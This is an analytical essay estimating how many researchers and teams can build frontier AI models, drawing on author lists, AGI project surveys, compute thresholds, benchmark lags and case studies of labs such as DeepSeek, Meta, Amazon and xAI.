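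The estimates therefore range from about 120 to about 3,900 people. Luan's 150 leaders fall within the top row. His total of 650 is less than half the smaller figure in the bottom row, so he must have used a stricter standard than being named on a paper. Rao's figure also suggests a stricter standard, because if all 356 DeepSeek authors could build a frontier model, one company would account for more than a third of his worldwide maximum.

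Each row has errors that can be partly corrected. The figure of 31 leaves out anyone who joined DeepSeek after its first main paper, even a researcher who arrived in 2025 and ran pre-training for the latest model. The study's earlier edition, *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025), found 31 people on all five of the papers then available. Anyone on all seven papers must have been on the first five, so these are probably the same 31 people.

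The figure of 356, by contrast, includes too many people. Zegart and Johnston (2025) point out in *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base* that DeepSeek changed its labels for authors between papers and that some of its lists include people who annotate data. The total also includes everyone who has since left, who should be in a count of people with experience but not in a count of current staff.

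Multiplying by the number of labs adds further errors. People who move between labs appear on more than one list, and Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (2026) describes the leading labs as one tightly connected ecosystem. For example, industry sources told 36氪 that Cheng Ye'an was a core contributor to Z.ai's GLM-4.5, then moved to Moonshot in 2026 and became an author of its K3 report. If a tenth of the names on all 11 lists were repeats, the high result would fall from 3,916 to about 3,500. Differences in lab size could easily have a larger effect. OpenAI has thousands of employees and may well have more than 356 people who do this work, so 3,916 is not a true upper limit.

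A cruder estimate for China uses figures from an intern at MiniMax, who told 凤凰网 that the country has five or six serious teams, each with four or five main stages of development, and no more than two or three people who really direct each stage. Multiplying these figures gives between 40 and 90 people. The article nonetheless concludes that there are at most 200, more than twice the highest result the intern's figures allow.

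York also said 200, and six teams with a core the size of DeepSeek's would have 186 people. That makes 200 plausible for China, although the two articles may be repeating a number that circulates among recruiters. The intern was also counting positions rather than everyone who could fill them. Two or three people may direct a stage because it needs no more, even if a dozen colleagues could take over. One of ByteDance's recruiters said the company's 2024 list of core researchers to recruit contained a few hundred names.

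These figures suggest that a few hundred people have led work on a major part of a frontier model, and that roughly 1,000 to 4,000 have contributed substantially to one. The second estimate is less certain because it relies on a single company's author lists and a guess about the size of the other labs.

### Where DeepSeek's researchers trained

Counting the people with these skills who have passed through a few American universities and companies would miss many of those at DeepSeek. In their Hoover Institution study, Johnston and Zegart could establish the affiliations of 271 authors, of whom 145, or 53.5%, had spent their entire recorded careers at Chinese institutions. Another 80 had a US affiliation at some point, and most of those were working in China by 2026.

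The other 85 authors had no known affiliation. The share who had worked only in China would be 41% if none of these 85 had, and 65% if all of them had. Even the lower figure means that two in five DeepSeek authors learned their work without studying or working abroad.

Only ten of the core group's 31 members, about a third, had purely Chinese careers, compared with just over half of all authors with known histories. The 80 people with US ties were also the most cited, averaging 4,108 citations each. Foreign experience may therefore have mattered more for the people who led the work than for those who joined later. This is weak evidence, though, because the core group is small and citations are an unreliable measure of skill here. The median citation count for the whole group rose from 249 to 681 in about a year, and Johnston and Zegart attribute part of the increase to the attention that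 DeepSeek's own 2025 papers received.

The study also gives a rough idea of how fast one lab can add experienced people. The first edition covered 223 authors and the second, about 14 months later, covered 356, which is 60% more despite a stricter rule for whom to include. A cumulative list of authors can hardly shrink, and some of the new authors will have made small contributions. The increase still fits Luan's view that people can learn this work in a few years if they have experienced colleagues.

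### Stating an estimate so that others can check it

The claim "Fewer than 1,000 people can build a frontier model" is almost impossible to check because it leaves open what "build" means, which models count, and whether someone who has never built one could be included. A version that others could check might be: "There is an 80% chance that, by 1 December 2026, between 300 and 1,500 people in the world had been one of the three most senior people on data, pre-training, reinforcement learning or infrastructure for a model that was within ten points of the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out." The figures are only illustrative, but another person could look up or ask about everything else in the sentence.

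The estimate needs a date because the standard for a leading model keeps rising. Someone who led a frontier training run in 2023 may not be able to lead one now, and the skills required could change as AI agents take over more of the research. The consultancy count by Schons and colleagues is a good example to follow for the rest of the estimate.

New model reports can then test the estimate. Suppose the estimate comes with a private list of 600 names. Over the following months, several labs' reports identify 40 people in senior roles, and 24 of them, or 60%, are on the list. The overlap method used for papers and profiles then puts the full group at about 1,000 people. If only 12 of the 40 were on the list, it would put the group at about 2,000. The test works badly for labs that don't say who did what. Some people missing from the list will also have learned the work after it was made,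 so the reports should come soon after the estimate.

Claims about who could do the work are harder to test, because a realistic trial costs as much as training a frontier model. But if hundreds of thousands of people have the ability, as Altman claims, and a lab hired 100 promising people from outside the usual companies and gave them compute and experienced colleagues, several of them should be leading parts of a frontier model within about four years. If labs kept trying this and almost none of the newcomers got that far, the lower estimates would look much more convincing.

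## Counting the teams

One way to count teams is to include every group that says it is trying to build strong AI, even a hobbyist with a website. Another is to include only groups whose models already come close to the best, but this leaves out a rich company whose first model is a month away.

### Counting by declared aim

The most thorough counts of teams by aim are now several years old. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017), from the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, found 45 projects in 30 countries. Baum searched Google and went through two online lists, 11 earlier technical surveys, eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* and seven years of papers from the AGI conference.

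Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum (2020) repeated the search in *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy*. They also drew on Crunchbase (a database of start-ups), GitHub (a site where programmers share code) and suggestions from readers of the first survey. They counted 72 projects, with a presence in 37 countries.

To be listed, a project had to be working towards AGI or an equivalent, such as human-level AI, and to have shown some sign of activity, even just a blog post, in the previous three years. A project that closed in 2019 still counted as active in 2020.

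The researchers excluded groups that worked only on deep learning, the neural-network methods behind today's frontier models, unless those groups explicitly aimed at AGI. There were too many such groups to check individually, and they would have dominated the count. The researchers also excluded 39 projects that claimed to focus on AGI but showed almost no work on it. Some of these may have used the term to attract attention.

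Most of the 72 projects were tiny:

| Full-time staff, approximately | Projects |
|---|---|
| 5 or fewer | 30 |
| 5 to 15 | 23 |
| 15 to 30 | 13 |
| 30 to 50 | 2 |
| 50 or more | 4 |

The four largest teams were DeepMind, OpenAI and two brain-simulation projects in Lausanne, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. Where a project didn't list its staff, the researchers estimated the number from LinkedIn. They also considered funding, publications and part-time helpers, so the staff ranges are only a guide.

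Private companies hosted 39 of the projects and universities 15. Six were at nonprofits, six at listed companies and three at government bodies, while seven had no institution at all. (Four projects had two types of host.) The most common stated goals were to benefit humanity (38 projects) and to advance knowledge (26). Only three projects gave profit as a goal, although 45 were at for-profit companies. The researchers recorded only explicit statements, so these figures are more reliable as a record of what companies put on their websites than as evidence of what they wanted.

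Nearly all of the increase from 45 projects in 2017 to 72 in 2020 came from the wider search. Of the 39 projects that were new to the list, 24 had been active in 2017 but Baum had missed them. Adding those, and one more that had since closed, brings the 2017 total to at least 70. Between the surveys 15 projects started and 13 stopped, for a net gain of two. Fitzgerald and colleagues found 26 of the 39 through Crunchbase, GitHub and readers. With only the 2017 methods, they would have counted 46 projects in 2020, one more than Baum did in 2017.

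The list was also a poor guide to which developers would lead later. Of the 11 leading developers of December 2026 (the four American leaders, Meta and the six Chinese companies), only three had a project on the list: OpenAI, Google through DeepMind, and Meta through a Facebook project called CommAI. Anthropic, xAI, DeepSeek and Moonshot did not exist yet. The researchers looked carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba and found none.

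### How many projects the surveys missed

Both surveys present their totals as lower bounds. The researchers used only public information, searched mainly in English, and could not detect secret projects. They found six projects that were already running in 2017 but launched a website only later, and they guessed that about six more were hidden in the same way in 2020. Including the 2020 group would raise that year's total to 78 and growth since 2017 from 3% to about 11%.

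Capture-recapture, the overlap method used earlier for papers and profiles, gives one estimate of what both surveys missed. If one list has n₁ projects, another has n₂, and m projects are on both, the estimated total is

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

The surveys had 33 projects in common, so the formula gives 45 × 72 / 33, or about 98. The two lists together name 84 different projects, which would leave about 14 that are on neither list.

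That result is close to meaningless, because the formula assumes a fixed population and two independent searches. Twelve of Baum's 45 projects had stopped by 2020, and the formula counts them as projects the second search missed. Fifteen projects on the 2020 list had not started in 2017.

Both problems disappear if the calculation covers only projects that were active at both dates. Baum's list had 33 of these and the 2020 survey had 57, including all 33 of Baum's. The formula then gives 33 × 57 / 33 = 57, which implies that no project was missed. But the 2020 search began by looking up every project on Baum's list, so it could hardly have missed any of the 33. The formula would therefore imply that no project was missed however bad the rest of the search was.

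Even two separate searches would tend to give too low a total, because some projects are much easier to find than others. Suppose there are 20 famous projects that every search finds and 100 obscure ones that each search has a 40% chance of finding. Each list will have about 60 projects, with about 36 on both, so the formula gives 60 × 60 / 36 = 100 when the true number is 120.

A rougher check uses the later survey to estimate how much the earlier one missed. Baum found 45 of at least 70 projects, or at most 64%. If the 2020 search had missed the same share, the true total that year would have been about 112. It probably missed a smaller share, because it used more sources.

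The missing projects were probably small. Of the 39 newly found ones, 37 had about 15 people or fewer and none had more than about 30. The exact total therefore matters mainly if a handful of people with a new idea could build strong AI.

### Counting by results

The loosest way to count teams by results is to include every organisation that has released a notable model. Epoch AI keeps a hand-picked list of models that advanced the state of the art, were historically significant or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI uses this list. American organisations contributed to 50 of the notable models of 2025, Chinese organisations to 30 and South Korean organisations to five. Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom had one each. OpenAI released 19, Google 12 and Alibaba 11.

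Stanford HAI names 20 organisations behind these models. Eight are American, 11 are Chinese (counting one in Hong Kong) and one, LG AI Research, is South Korean. China had more organisations on the list than the United States, but fewer models. Four of the 20 are academic institutions, which mostly appear because their researchers worked on models with companies. Excluding them leaves 16.

A stricter test is how much compute went into training. The usual threshold is 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. According to Epoch AI, the European Union's AI Act uses this threshold to identify models that pose "systemic risks". By about mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models above it, from 12 developers. Seven were American (OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Nvidia and Inflection), three were Chinese (ByteDance, Z.ai and Huawei), one was French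 (Mistral) and one was Saudi (Aramco).

To find them, Epoch AI reviewed the releases of companies known to have enough hardware, then searched leaderboards for strong models from anyone else. Many developers don't disclose their compute, so Epoch AI often had to estimate it from a model's test scores. When it tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. The count of 12 is uncertain, because Aramco, Inflection and Huawei were above the threshold by a tenth or less, and Epoch AI could not rule out another 22 models. Adding Alibaba would make it 13, since Epoch AI estimates the compute for its Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, at 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

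A fixed compute threshold also gets easier to meet over time. Compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI, and the largest training run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Counting only developers with a model trained on at least a tenth of that compute reduces the total from 12 to five, all American: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI.

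But some developers use compute far more efficiently than others, so a count based on compute alone will miss teams like Moonshot. Its Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, used about 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below even the European line, and scored 148 on the Epoch Capabilities Index. Grok 4, released six months earlier, scored 147 with about 86 times as much compute.

### Counting by lag

The most direct test is the lag between one team reaching a capability and another matching it. The table estimates each developer's lag by converting the gap between its best model's score and the record into months, using the scores that Epoch AI had published by May 2026. According to Epoch AI, the record has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived in September 2024, so each point corresponds to a little under a month.

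| Developer | Best scored model | Score | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159.4 | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 156.6 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156.2 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155.1 | 4.2 | 3.6 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 151.6 | 7.8 | 6.6 |
| Alibaba | Qwen 3.6 Max (Preview) | 150.2 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 149.9 | 9.4 | 8.1 |
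| xAI | Grok 4 | 147.4 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 146.5 | 12.9 | 11.0 |

Nine developers were within a year of the best model, seven within nine months, four within six months and three within three months. These are minimum counts, because some models had no score yet. Grok 4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 were also several months old by then, and their developers' newer models may have been closer to the best one.

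The split between countries depends heavily on how far behind the leading models a developer can be and still count. Epoch AI found that from 2023 to the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. A three-month limit would have excluded every Chinese developer throughout that period, and a 14-month limit would always have included at least one.

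A rival's release can push a developer past the limit without any change in the developer's own abilities. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, the model was 6.1 points behind the record, or about five months. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which put Moonshot more than six months behind. It would be fairer to count any developer that had a release within the limit in the past year. Leads are short anyway. GPT-4 stayed on top for about a year, but when Epoch AI compared models in 2026, no later one had led for much more than three months.

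Converting points into months is also unreliable. Epoch AI puts the average gap between the best open-weight models and the best closed ones in 2026 at 8 points and at four months. But at 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The two estimates of the delay can differ because the top score rises in jumps. To avoid the conversion, one can look up when a leading model first reached the trailing model's score. By that method, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind, since Google's Gemini 3 Pro had passed its score the previous November.

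Progress has also sped up since. The record of 174 in November 2026 was nearly 15 points above GPT-5.5 Pro's score, less than seven months after that model came out. That is about twice the old rate, so the same gap in points now represents roughly half as many months. Epoch AI sometimes revises its scores by a point or two, which could explain part of the speedup but probably not most of it.

The choice of tests matters at least as much. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found open models 8 to 10 months behind on those with private questions but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones. Developers can prepare for public tests, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to the truth. A developer's own choice of tests is even less reliable. Moonshot published 35 results for its Kimi K3 in July 2026. According to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to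 the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them but Claude Fable 5 on only 12.

Put together, the counts shrink like this:

| Test | Date | Total | US | China | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aims to build AGI | 2020 | 72 | 32 | 5 | 35 |
| Released a notable model | 2025 | at least 20 | 8 | 11 | 1 |
| The same, without academic institutions | 2025 | at least 16 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
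| Trained a model with over 10²⁵ FLOP | mid-2025 | 12 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Within 12 months of the best model | May 2026 | at least 9 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Within 9 months | May 2026 | at least 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Trained a model with at least 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP | mid-2025 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 6 months | May 2026 | at least 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Within 3 months | May 2026 | at least 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Level with the best model | late November 2026 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

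The 35 projects elsewhere in 2020 include two with no known location. The teams in one row aren't always a subset of those in another. For example, xAI had trained the largest known model but was about ten months behind the frontier in May 2026, while Moonshot was closer to it with far less compute.

For a pact on the pace of development, the most useful limit seems to be six to twelve months behind the leading team. If the others slow down, a team eight months behind could take the lead within a year, but a team two years behind couldn't do so immediately. On the May figures, at least four to nine teams are within that limit.

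### Groups that are hard to classify

One company can contain several groups. The 2020 survey counted DeepMind but left out Google Brain, another Google group, because it worked mostly on narrower AI. Stanford HAI counts DeepMind's models under Google. Two groups in a company are best counted as separate teams if they have separate leaders and each could carry on if the company closed the other. Groups that share one plan and one main training run are one team, even if they have different names.

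The opposite mistake is to count one team twice because it has two names. Epoch AI credits GLM-4.6 to both Z.ai and Tsinghua University, and both are among Stanford HAI's 20 organisations. The 2020 survey listed OpenCog and SingularityNET as two projects, although Ben Goertzel led both and SingularityNET used OpenCog's technology.

Many firms sell a model they made by adapting someone else's. Epoch AI does not count these versions separately, so a dozen companies that each adjusted Meta's Llama 3.1 add nothing to its total. This rule is right for counting frontier labs, since a firm that only adapts models depends on another developer to publish the next base model. The rule is harder to justify when the extra training is very large. A firm that starts from an open model and spends heavily on reinforcement learning may learn much of what a frontier lab knows, and could later train its own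 model from scratch.

Secret state projects are the hardest to count. Fitzgerald and colleagues found nine projects with military connections, but these were mostly funding for basic research. They found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes, though they noted that such a programme might be classified and left secret programmes outside the survey's scope. A small one could easily exist without outsiders knowing. A project on the scale of the leading labs would be harder to hide, because it needs a huge data centre. Epoch AI tracks such data centres with satellite images and permits, and the largest it knows of has about 1.1 gigawatts of power capacity. But a government could also work inside a company's data centre, where satellite images would show nothing unusual. The best entry for secret projects is "none known", with a note that the evidence is weak.

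### Neolabs

The most important borderline group is the neolabs, new companies founded mainly to do AI research, often by people who left a frontier lab. Fortune (2026) calls them a new generation of frontier AI companies and lists Thinking Machines and Ineffable Intelligence among them. Some are trying approaches that the large labs have neglected. A new neolab may have money and excellent researchers but no model, so it would score zero on any measure based on results.

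Estimates of the number of teams vary. Radical Ventures, an investment firm, counts more than 40, which raised $40 billion in three years. The firm has an interest in the field looking active, since it led the $1.2 billion first funding round of Discovery Loop, a new company from Google's former chief scientist Jeff Dean, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Startups*. The web-search service Keenable ran two automated scans with data to 2 September 2026. Keenable's *90 new AI labs in five years* (2026) lists 90 labs founded since the start of 2022, 44 of which have only one web page as a source. Keenable's *27 AI labs founded since 2021 raised about $54.66B* (2026) focuses on funding and lists only 27 labs, even though it covers an extra year.

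Funding greatly limits how many teams could build strong AI. In the scan of 27 labs, the top five hold 77% of the funding. The other 22 share about $12.6 billion, or $570 million each on average. At the development costs given earlier, a typical lab in that group could perhaps afford one serious attempt, with little left over.

Counting experienced staff narrows the field further. FutureSearch, a forecasting service, looked for people at neolabs who had held senior posts at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. It could confirm roughly five to nine at Thinking Machines, four or five at Ineffable and only a small core at Reflection AI, which has about 320 employees. The MiniMax intern estimated that directing every stage of a frontier model takes between 8 and 15 people. Most of these companies would fall short, although FutureSearch didn't count anyone who learned the work at Meta, xAI or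 a Chinese lab.

Neolabs can also lose the people who made them worth counting. Fortune (2026) reported that by January 2026 Thinking Machines had lost at least five prominent staff, including Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz, and that Meta had hired away Daniel Gross, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence. It suggested that neolabs can't pay many employees as much as larger companies can. A count of neolabs should therefore include a date, and whoever makes it should check that the founders are still there.

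A compromise is to weight each neolab by its chance of success, because leaving them all out makes the count of possible teams too low and counting each as a full team makes it far too high. If 40 neolabs each had a 5% chance (an invented figure) of getting within a year of the best model by the end of 2028, they would add two teams on average. Using Keenable's list of 90 would not double that, because the extra 50 are mostly obscure companies whose chances are probably well below 5%.

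## Checking whether skill is what keeps other teams out

Only a few hundred people seem to have led work on a major part of a frontier model, and in May 2026 at least nine developers were within a year of the best one. The developers near the front have skilled people, but they also have a great deal of money and compute, so the small number of teams doesn't show which of these the others lack.

One way to check is to pick a possible barrier and look for a team that had everything else. If the team caught up anyway, the missing thing wasn't a barrier for it. If it stayed behind, the missing thing may be the reason, and the evidence is much stronger if the team later got it and then caught up. Real teams only roughly fit the test:

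| Possible barrier | Team to look for | Closest cases |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Has money, compute and data but too few capable researchers | Meta in 2025, Amazon |
| Compute | Has capable researchers and money but can't get enough chips | DeepSeek, Moonshot |
| Money | Has capable researchers but little funding | University groups, most neolabs |
| Data | Has researchers and chips but no large product to collect data from | DeepSeek |
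| Tacit knowledge | Has able researchers who never worked at a leading lab | DeepSeek's China-trained staff |

Money and compute are usually the same barrier, because a company with billions of dollars can buy or rent chips. China is an exception, because US export controls can stop a rich company there from getting the chips it wants.

### xAI and Meta

Elon Musk founded xAI in July 2023. By early September 2024 the company had switched on a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in Tennessee, which Musk said had taken 122 days from start to finish (Fortune, 2024). Its Grok 4 was one of the best models available when it came out in July 2025. The company then fell well behind before recovering in August 2026 with Grok 4.6. *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026), by the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, placed the model level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol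 and behind only Anthropic's models.

That position didn't last. In September Musk expected a future Grok 4.9 to match GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable, according to IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026). IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reported that in November he said the unreleased Grok 4.8 would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5. He has often been too optimistic about his own products, so the November admission is stronger evidence than the September forecast.

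A new company with enough money therefore needed about two years to reach the frontier, so an organisation doesn't need a decade of its own experience to get there. The case is much weaker evidence about the importance of individual skill. xAI had to build an organisation and a data centre, but its founding team came largely from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and other established labs and already knew the work.

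Meta is better evidence about skill. It had compute, money, data from billions of users and a long-established research group, yet its Llama 4 models of April 2025 failed. Futurism's *Missing Spark* quotes Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as saying that Mark Zuckerberg lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Meta then spent hundreds of millions of dollars on new researchers. It also paid $14.3 billion for a stake in the data company Scale AI and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, according to Techpoint Africa.

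The new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs, released its first model after nine months. Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark* (2026) ranked it fourth in April 2026, although it was weak at coding and agentic work, as *Life After Llama* points out. The leaders were moving too. The Decoder's *Meta's Muse Spark is its first frontier model* noted that Meta had caught up on paper just after Anthropic had raised the bar again. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Muse Spark 1.1* (2026) had Meta nine points behind the leading model. The gap was seven points in *Muse Spark 1.2* (2026), published in August. By September, according to *Muse Spark 1.3* (2026), only two Anthropic models scored higher than Meta's best, which was then open only to its partners. (Artificial Analysis rescored older models during these months, so the gap within each report is a better guide than the scores themselves.)

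Meta changed its people more than anything else, and its results improved within a year. This suggests that skill, or at least how Meta had organised it, had been holding the company back. But Meta also redesigned its model's architecture and gained a large data supplier, and nobody knows how the old group's next model would have done.

Meta's recovery also doesn't show how many companies could do the same. Meta hired many of its new researchers from other labs, which moved experience between companies but created little of it. Suppose 400 people have led a major part of a frontier model, and a new lab needs 12 of them (both figures are illustrative). One company can hire 12 fairly easily if it pays enough. Ten companies trying at once would need 120, or 30% of everyone with that experience, and most of those people already have jobs they may like.

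### Amazon

Amazon appears at first to have lacked only skill. It designs its own AI chips and runs a huge cloud business. Early in 2026 it expected to invest about $200 billion that year, CRN reported, and the forecast has since risen to $220 billion (Herrera, 2026, *Why Amazon isn’t done with AI models yet*). Yet in June Peter DeSantis, who runs its AI work, admitted that its models "haven't been at the very frontier" for the most demanding uses. He hoped to have a leading model within about a year (Stan, 2026, *Amazon AI chief admits models lag OpenAI and Anthropic*).

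Amazon had already tried to gain skill by hiring. It set up its AGI Lab in December 2024 around several dozen people from Adept, including David Luan, and the team grew to about 80. More than a dozen of the Adept hires, including Luan, then left, and Amazon closed the lab's site in July 2026, according to GeekWire. Rohit Prasad, who had led the wider AGI organisation since 2023, was due to leave at the end of 2025, according to Fortune's *Amazon shakes up its AI leadership* (2025).

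When Amazon closed its AGI Lab, a separate team under Pieter Abbeel, a robotics professor at Berkeley, carried on with frontier models. Despite its name, the lab had mainly built agents. Amazon stopped developing most of its Nova models to concentrate on the work of Abbeel's team (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon winds down most of its Nova AI models*). The Next Web's *Amazon just shut its AGI Lab* called the closure the clearest sign yet that Amazon had stepped back from the race, but that now looks wrong.

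The team released its model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) reports that Ergo scored 74.2 on DeepSWE, a public coding test, slightly more than Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra. On coding tasks from Amazon's own businesses, which Amazon kept out of the training data, Ergo scored 65.4, while Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Astra 80.8. The private result is probably the better guide. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released in April, scored 55.3 on the same private tasks, so Amazon was less than eight months behind on them. On a set of very long tasks, though, Ergo scored only 20.5, against 72.6 for Claude Fable 5.2.

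Amazon's slow progress has several explanations besides a lack of skill. Its $220 billion pays for cloud customers' data centres, robots and satellites as well as AI research. According to 李 in *算力资源有限，亚马逊砍掉多款自研AI，All in“旗舰大模型”*, Amazon dropped the other models because its compute was limited. It had also spread its researchers across text, image and video models. And it may have had less reason to hurry than xAI, because it has invested $33 billion in Anthropic and earns money when its cloud customers use other companies' models. Still, the departures show that a company can buy an experienced team and fail to keep it.

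### DeepSeek and the supply of chips

DeepSeek had capable people and money, but not enough chips. Liang Wenfeng founded it in 2023 with backing from his hedge fund, High-Flyer. He told the Chinese outlet 暗涌 in 2024 that money had never been a problem, but bans on advanced chips were. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes training on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips. The run took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or roughly 57 days with every chip in use. By then, xAI's cluster had 49 times as many chips.

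DeepSeek's model nevertheless came close to the leading American models, and the company soon reproduced their reasoning methods. A capable team can evidently build a model nearly as good as the best with far less compute. But DeepSeek has not taken the lead, and in May 2026 its best scored model was about 11 months behind. Nobody knows whether it would have taken the lead with more chips.

The case also suggests that other possible barriers are weaker than they look. DeepSeek has no social network or search engine to supply data. Meta had both data and chips and still fell behind. Many of DeepSeek's authors learned the work entirely in China, although they may have picked up some tacit knowledge from colleagues who had worked abroad. DeepSeek could also read American labs' papers and study their models, which is much easier than discovering the methods on its own.

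Bogaart and colleagues report that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. The capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year. If both countries' supplies grew at that rate, China would take just over two years to reach the current US level. Yet Chinese models trailed American ones by only seven months on average between 2023 and 2025. If a country's compute alone determined how good its models were, the lag would be more than three times as long.

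Efficient methods and distillation probably explain part of the difference. Another part comes from the figure counting chips by the country they are in instead of the company that uses them. Chinese labs have been able to use Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them.

A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to overseas computing power entirely, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

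A longer gap between releases would make Moonshot's average lag much worse. Suppose each new model comes out five months behind the best one and the frontier advances at a steady rate. Just before its next release, Moonshot would be 11 months behind if releases were six months apart, and 17 months behind if they were a year apart.

This could become an unusually clean test of how much compute matters, because the same researchers would be working with fewer chips. But the United States is also cracking down on distillation, so if Moonshot slows down, either measure could be the cause.

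### The compute divide before ChatGPT

Concern about unequal access to compute is older than today's large models. Ahmed and Wahed (2020), in *The De-democratization of AI*, studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences to find out which groups gained after 2012, when a network trained on graphics processors won an image-recognition contest and deep learning suddenly became popular. They used conferences outside AI, which deep learning's rise had hardly affected, to estimate how much each group would have published at AI conferences without it.

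Large technology firms published 44 more papers a year at each AI conference than predicted. The 50 highest-ranked universities published 40 more, while universities ranked 201 to 300 published 14 fewer and those ranked 301 to 500 published five fewer. Ahmed and Wahed attribute the divide partly to computing power, because the firms' papers dealt more with deep learning, which needs a lot of computing power.

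The study can't separate the effect of compute from that of skill, though, because the same firms were hiring away the universities' experts. Ahmed and Wahed cite a count of 180 academics who left North American universities for large firms between 2004 and 2018. A lower-ranked university that stopped publishing at AI conferences may have lacked chips, good researchers, or both.

### Could a small team do it with a new method?

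In all these cases the newcomers used much the same methods as the leaders, which favours whoever has the most compute. A team with a better method might need less. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs the neolab Safe Superintelligence (SSI), argued this in an interview with Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. He accepted that more compute helps build the very best system, but thought proving a new idea works takes far less.

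As historical evidence, he cited AlexNet, which won the 2012 contest and was trained on two graphics processors. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed between 8 and 64 of the processors available in 2017, which he compared to about two of today's. He also argued that SSI's $3 billion goes further than it seems to, because larger companies spend much of their money on running models for customers and divide their research among many products.

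Patel replied that the transformer became the standard only after people had tested it with more and more compute, and Sutskever agreed. Patel asked how SSI, if it had 50 ideas, would know which was the next transformer and which would fail at a larger size. He also cited public estimates that OpenAI was spending $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, more than SSI had raised in total.

Sutskever's answer was that a company divides its resources for experiments among many research directions, so each gets a small share. Suppose OpenAI split $5.5 billion a year equally among ten directions, while SSI spent $1 billion a year for three years on one. In this hypothetical case, each OpenAI direction would get $550 million a year, a little over half of what SSI spent on its own. But SSI would have to choose the right direction, whereas OpenAI would need only one of its ten to be right.

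Sutskever's examples also leave out the cost of failed ideas. AlexNet and the transformer were cheap to test, but so were many ideas that led nowhere. Suppose one of 50 ideas works, and a team needs a $20 million experiment to judge each one. Finding the one that works would cost up to $1 billion, and about half that on average. SSI could afford this, but a university group or a few friends could not. Cheaper preliminary tests would lower the total, as long as they didn't reject an idea that only works at a large scale.

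So Sutskever is probably right that a well-funded neolab can find an important new method, but it is less clear whether it could keep the lead. The transformer came from Google, which already had plenty of compute. AlexNet came from the University of Toronto, but its inventors, including Sutskever, soon joined Google. If a small team proves its idea in public, a larger company may be the first to use it at full scale.

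Some writers on AI risk forums think the number of possible teams is much larger. They argue that AI methods are usually simple once someone has found them, that compute keeps getting cheaper, and that many engineers can already list the likely missing parts of an AGI. Bergal, writing for the research group AI Impacts, worried that a very large number of people might become able to build unsafe AGI before anyone could build safe AGI. She reasoned that small teams follow close behind large ones and reproduce their results with far fewer resources.

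Events since then support the "close behind" part better than the "small" part. DeepSeek and Moonshot followed the leaders within months, but DeepSeek had hundreds of researchers. A team that knows the likely parts is also still far from a working design. Six plausible ways to give a model long-term memory make 63 possible combinations, and testing each at $10 million would cost $630 million. Researchers with good judgement rule out most of those combinations before testing, but that skill is scarce.

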